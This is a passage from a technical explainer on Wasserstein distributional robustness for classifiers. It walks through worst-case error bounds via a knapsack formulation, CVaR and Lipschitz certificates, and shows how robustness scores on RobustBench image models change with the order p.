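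### The distance to misclassification

Nam Ho-Nguyen and Stephen Wright bound the error without going through a training loss, in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*. For each data point, let d_i be the distance to the nearest input that the classifier gets wrong under the same label. It is zero if the classifier already gets the point wrong. An adversary who only wants to cause mistakes has no reason to move a point anywhere else, so for p = 1 the duality formula becomes

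worst-case error = inf over γ > 0 of { γε + average of max(0, 1 − γd_i) }.

The same quantity is also the optimal value of a fractional knapsack problem, the problem of filling a bag of limited capacity with divisible goods. Let v_i, which is between 0 and 1/n, be the amount of probability that the adversary moves from point i. The adversary maximises v_1 + … + v_n while keeping d_1v_1 + … + d_nv_n at or below ε. The best strategy is to move as much probability as possible from the nearest point, then from the next nearest, and so on until the limit ε is reached.

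Suppose four equally weighted points are at distances 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 from their nearest misclassified inputs, and an adversary has an average budget of 0.05. Moving all of the first point uses ¼ × 0.1 = 0.025. The remaining 0.025 is enough to move a probability of 0.125 from the second point, which is half of it. The worst-case error is therefore 0.25 + 0.125 = 37.5%. A pointwise adversary that can move each point by at most 0.05 causes no errors, because the nearest misclassified input is 0.1 away.

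The full list of distances determines a network's accuracy under attack exactly. A single number is not enough, and Bai and colleagues write that there is no immediate connection between the largest distortion a network can withstand and its accuracy under attack. Ho-Nguyen and Wright use the CVaR of the distances, which here is the average of the smallest fraction α of them. The worst-case error is at most α exactly when α times this average is at least the budget ε. In the example, the smallest 37.5% of the distances average 0.133, and 0.375 × 0.133 equals the budget of 0.05, so the worst-case error is at most 37.5%.

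Hu and colleagues showed that the worst-case error over an f-divergence ball depends only on the ordinary error rate. Over a Wasserstein ball, it also depends on how far the correctly classified points are from being misclassified. The smallest of these distances is the classifier's margin. If each point can move by at most 0.05, two classifiers that make no mistakes on the data and have margins of 0.06 and 0.3 both have a worst-case error of zero, so training does not favour either. For a small enough order-1 Wasserstein ball, however, Ho-Nguyen and Wright prove that robust training picks a classifier with the fewest mistakes and, among those, the largest margin. The radius must be very small for large datasets. With 10,000 equally weighted points and a largest possible margin of 0.1, it has to be below 0.00001. At larger radii, the optimal classifiers are those that maximise the CVaR of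 the distances.

For a linear classifier, the distance of a correctly classified point is its margin divided by ‖θ‖\_\*. Robust training then minimises ε‖θ‖\_\* plus the average ramp loss, which is the hinge loss capped at 1. The cap limits the influence of mislabelled examples, and in Ho-Nguyen and Wright's experiments it made training more robust to them than the hinge loss did. The cap also makes the problem non-convex, but standard descent methods still appeared to find the global minimum. Ho-Nguyen and Wright prove that this minimum is the only stationary point when the data distribution is spherically symmetric.

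For deep networks, the distances are hard to compute. Deciding whether a ReLU network makes a mistake within a given distance of a data point is the kind of problem that Katz and colleagues proved NP-complete. A certificate needs only a proven lower limit on each distance, because smaller distances can only raise the computed error. A Lipschitz constant provides such a limit. If the right class leads by m in score, and no lead can shrink by more than G per unit of distance, the nearest mistake is at least m/G away. The resulting error bound is again looser. If the proven distances in the example were half the true ones, the knapsack would give a bound of 55% instead of 37.5%.

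Kumar and colleagues add noise to the inputs, so they don't need distances to misclassification. Their theorem applies to any performance score between 0 and 1, so it also covers tasks such as finding an object in an image, where the score is the overlap between the predicted and the true region.

### Why scores at the same radius are not comparable

Published robustness scores usually give the accuracy against a pointwise adversary, whereas many distributional certificates are for p = 1. For a finite order p, the knapsack has costs d_i^p and a budget of ε^p. The four points from the example give very different results at the same radius of 0.05:

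| Order p | Worst-case error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 3 | 12.5% |
| ∞ (pointwise) | 0% |

The pointwise error and the order-1 error can differ by nearly 100 percentage points. If every data point were 0.051 from the nearest mistake, the pointwise error at a radius of 0.05 would be zero and the order-1 error would be 98%.

A pointwise certificate at a radius R larger than ε also limits the worst-case error at radius ε. An adversary with budget ε can move at most a fraction (ε/R)^p of the probability a distance of R or more. If only a fraction q of the data has a mistake closer than R, the worst-case error is therefore at most q + (ε/R)^p. For example, with p = 1, a classifier with no mistakes within 0.5 of any data point has a worst-case error of at most 10% at radius 0.05.

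Le and colleagues measured the gap on 18 image classifiers from RobustBench. The table below shows four of them, with the lowest accuracy any of their searches found for each. The radius is a pixel change of 8/255 for the two CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

| Network and dataset | Unaltered images | p = ∞ | p = 2 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
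| WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 93.7% | 73.8% | 42.6% | 28.5% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 84.6% | 55.5% | 25.2% | 12.9% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 65.5% | 27.7% | 4.1% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 52.9% | 25.3% | 2.7% | 0.0% |

These figures are upper bounds on the robust accuracy, so no valid certificate can guarantee more. For the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, an order-1 certificate at 8/255 cannot guarantee an accuracy above 12.9%. A certified accuracy of 10% would therefore be close to the best possible, even though it is far below the pointwise score of 55.5%.

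The lower accuracies do not require drastic changes to the images. The order-1 adversary has to alter about 72% of the images to bring this network's accuracy from 84.6% to 12.9%. Its budget is an average of 8 brightness levels over all images, so the altered images change by at most about 11 levels on average.

In an earlier version of the paper, Le and colleagues concluded that standard benchmarks significantly overestimate robustness. That is true if the adversary has a single perturbation budget to divide among all the images. If each image can change by at most the same small amount, the pointwise score is the right measure and the order-1 figure is too pessimistic.

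The choice can also change which network looks better. On CIFAR-10 under the pointwise limit, a WideResNet-70-16 by Wang and colleagues (2023) had an accuracy of 70.8%, and a smaller WideResNet-28-10 by Xu and colleagues (2023) had 65.8%. The smaller network was more accurate for p = 2 (40.8% against 38.3%) and for p = 1 (27.7% against 24.9%).
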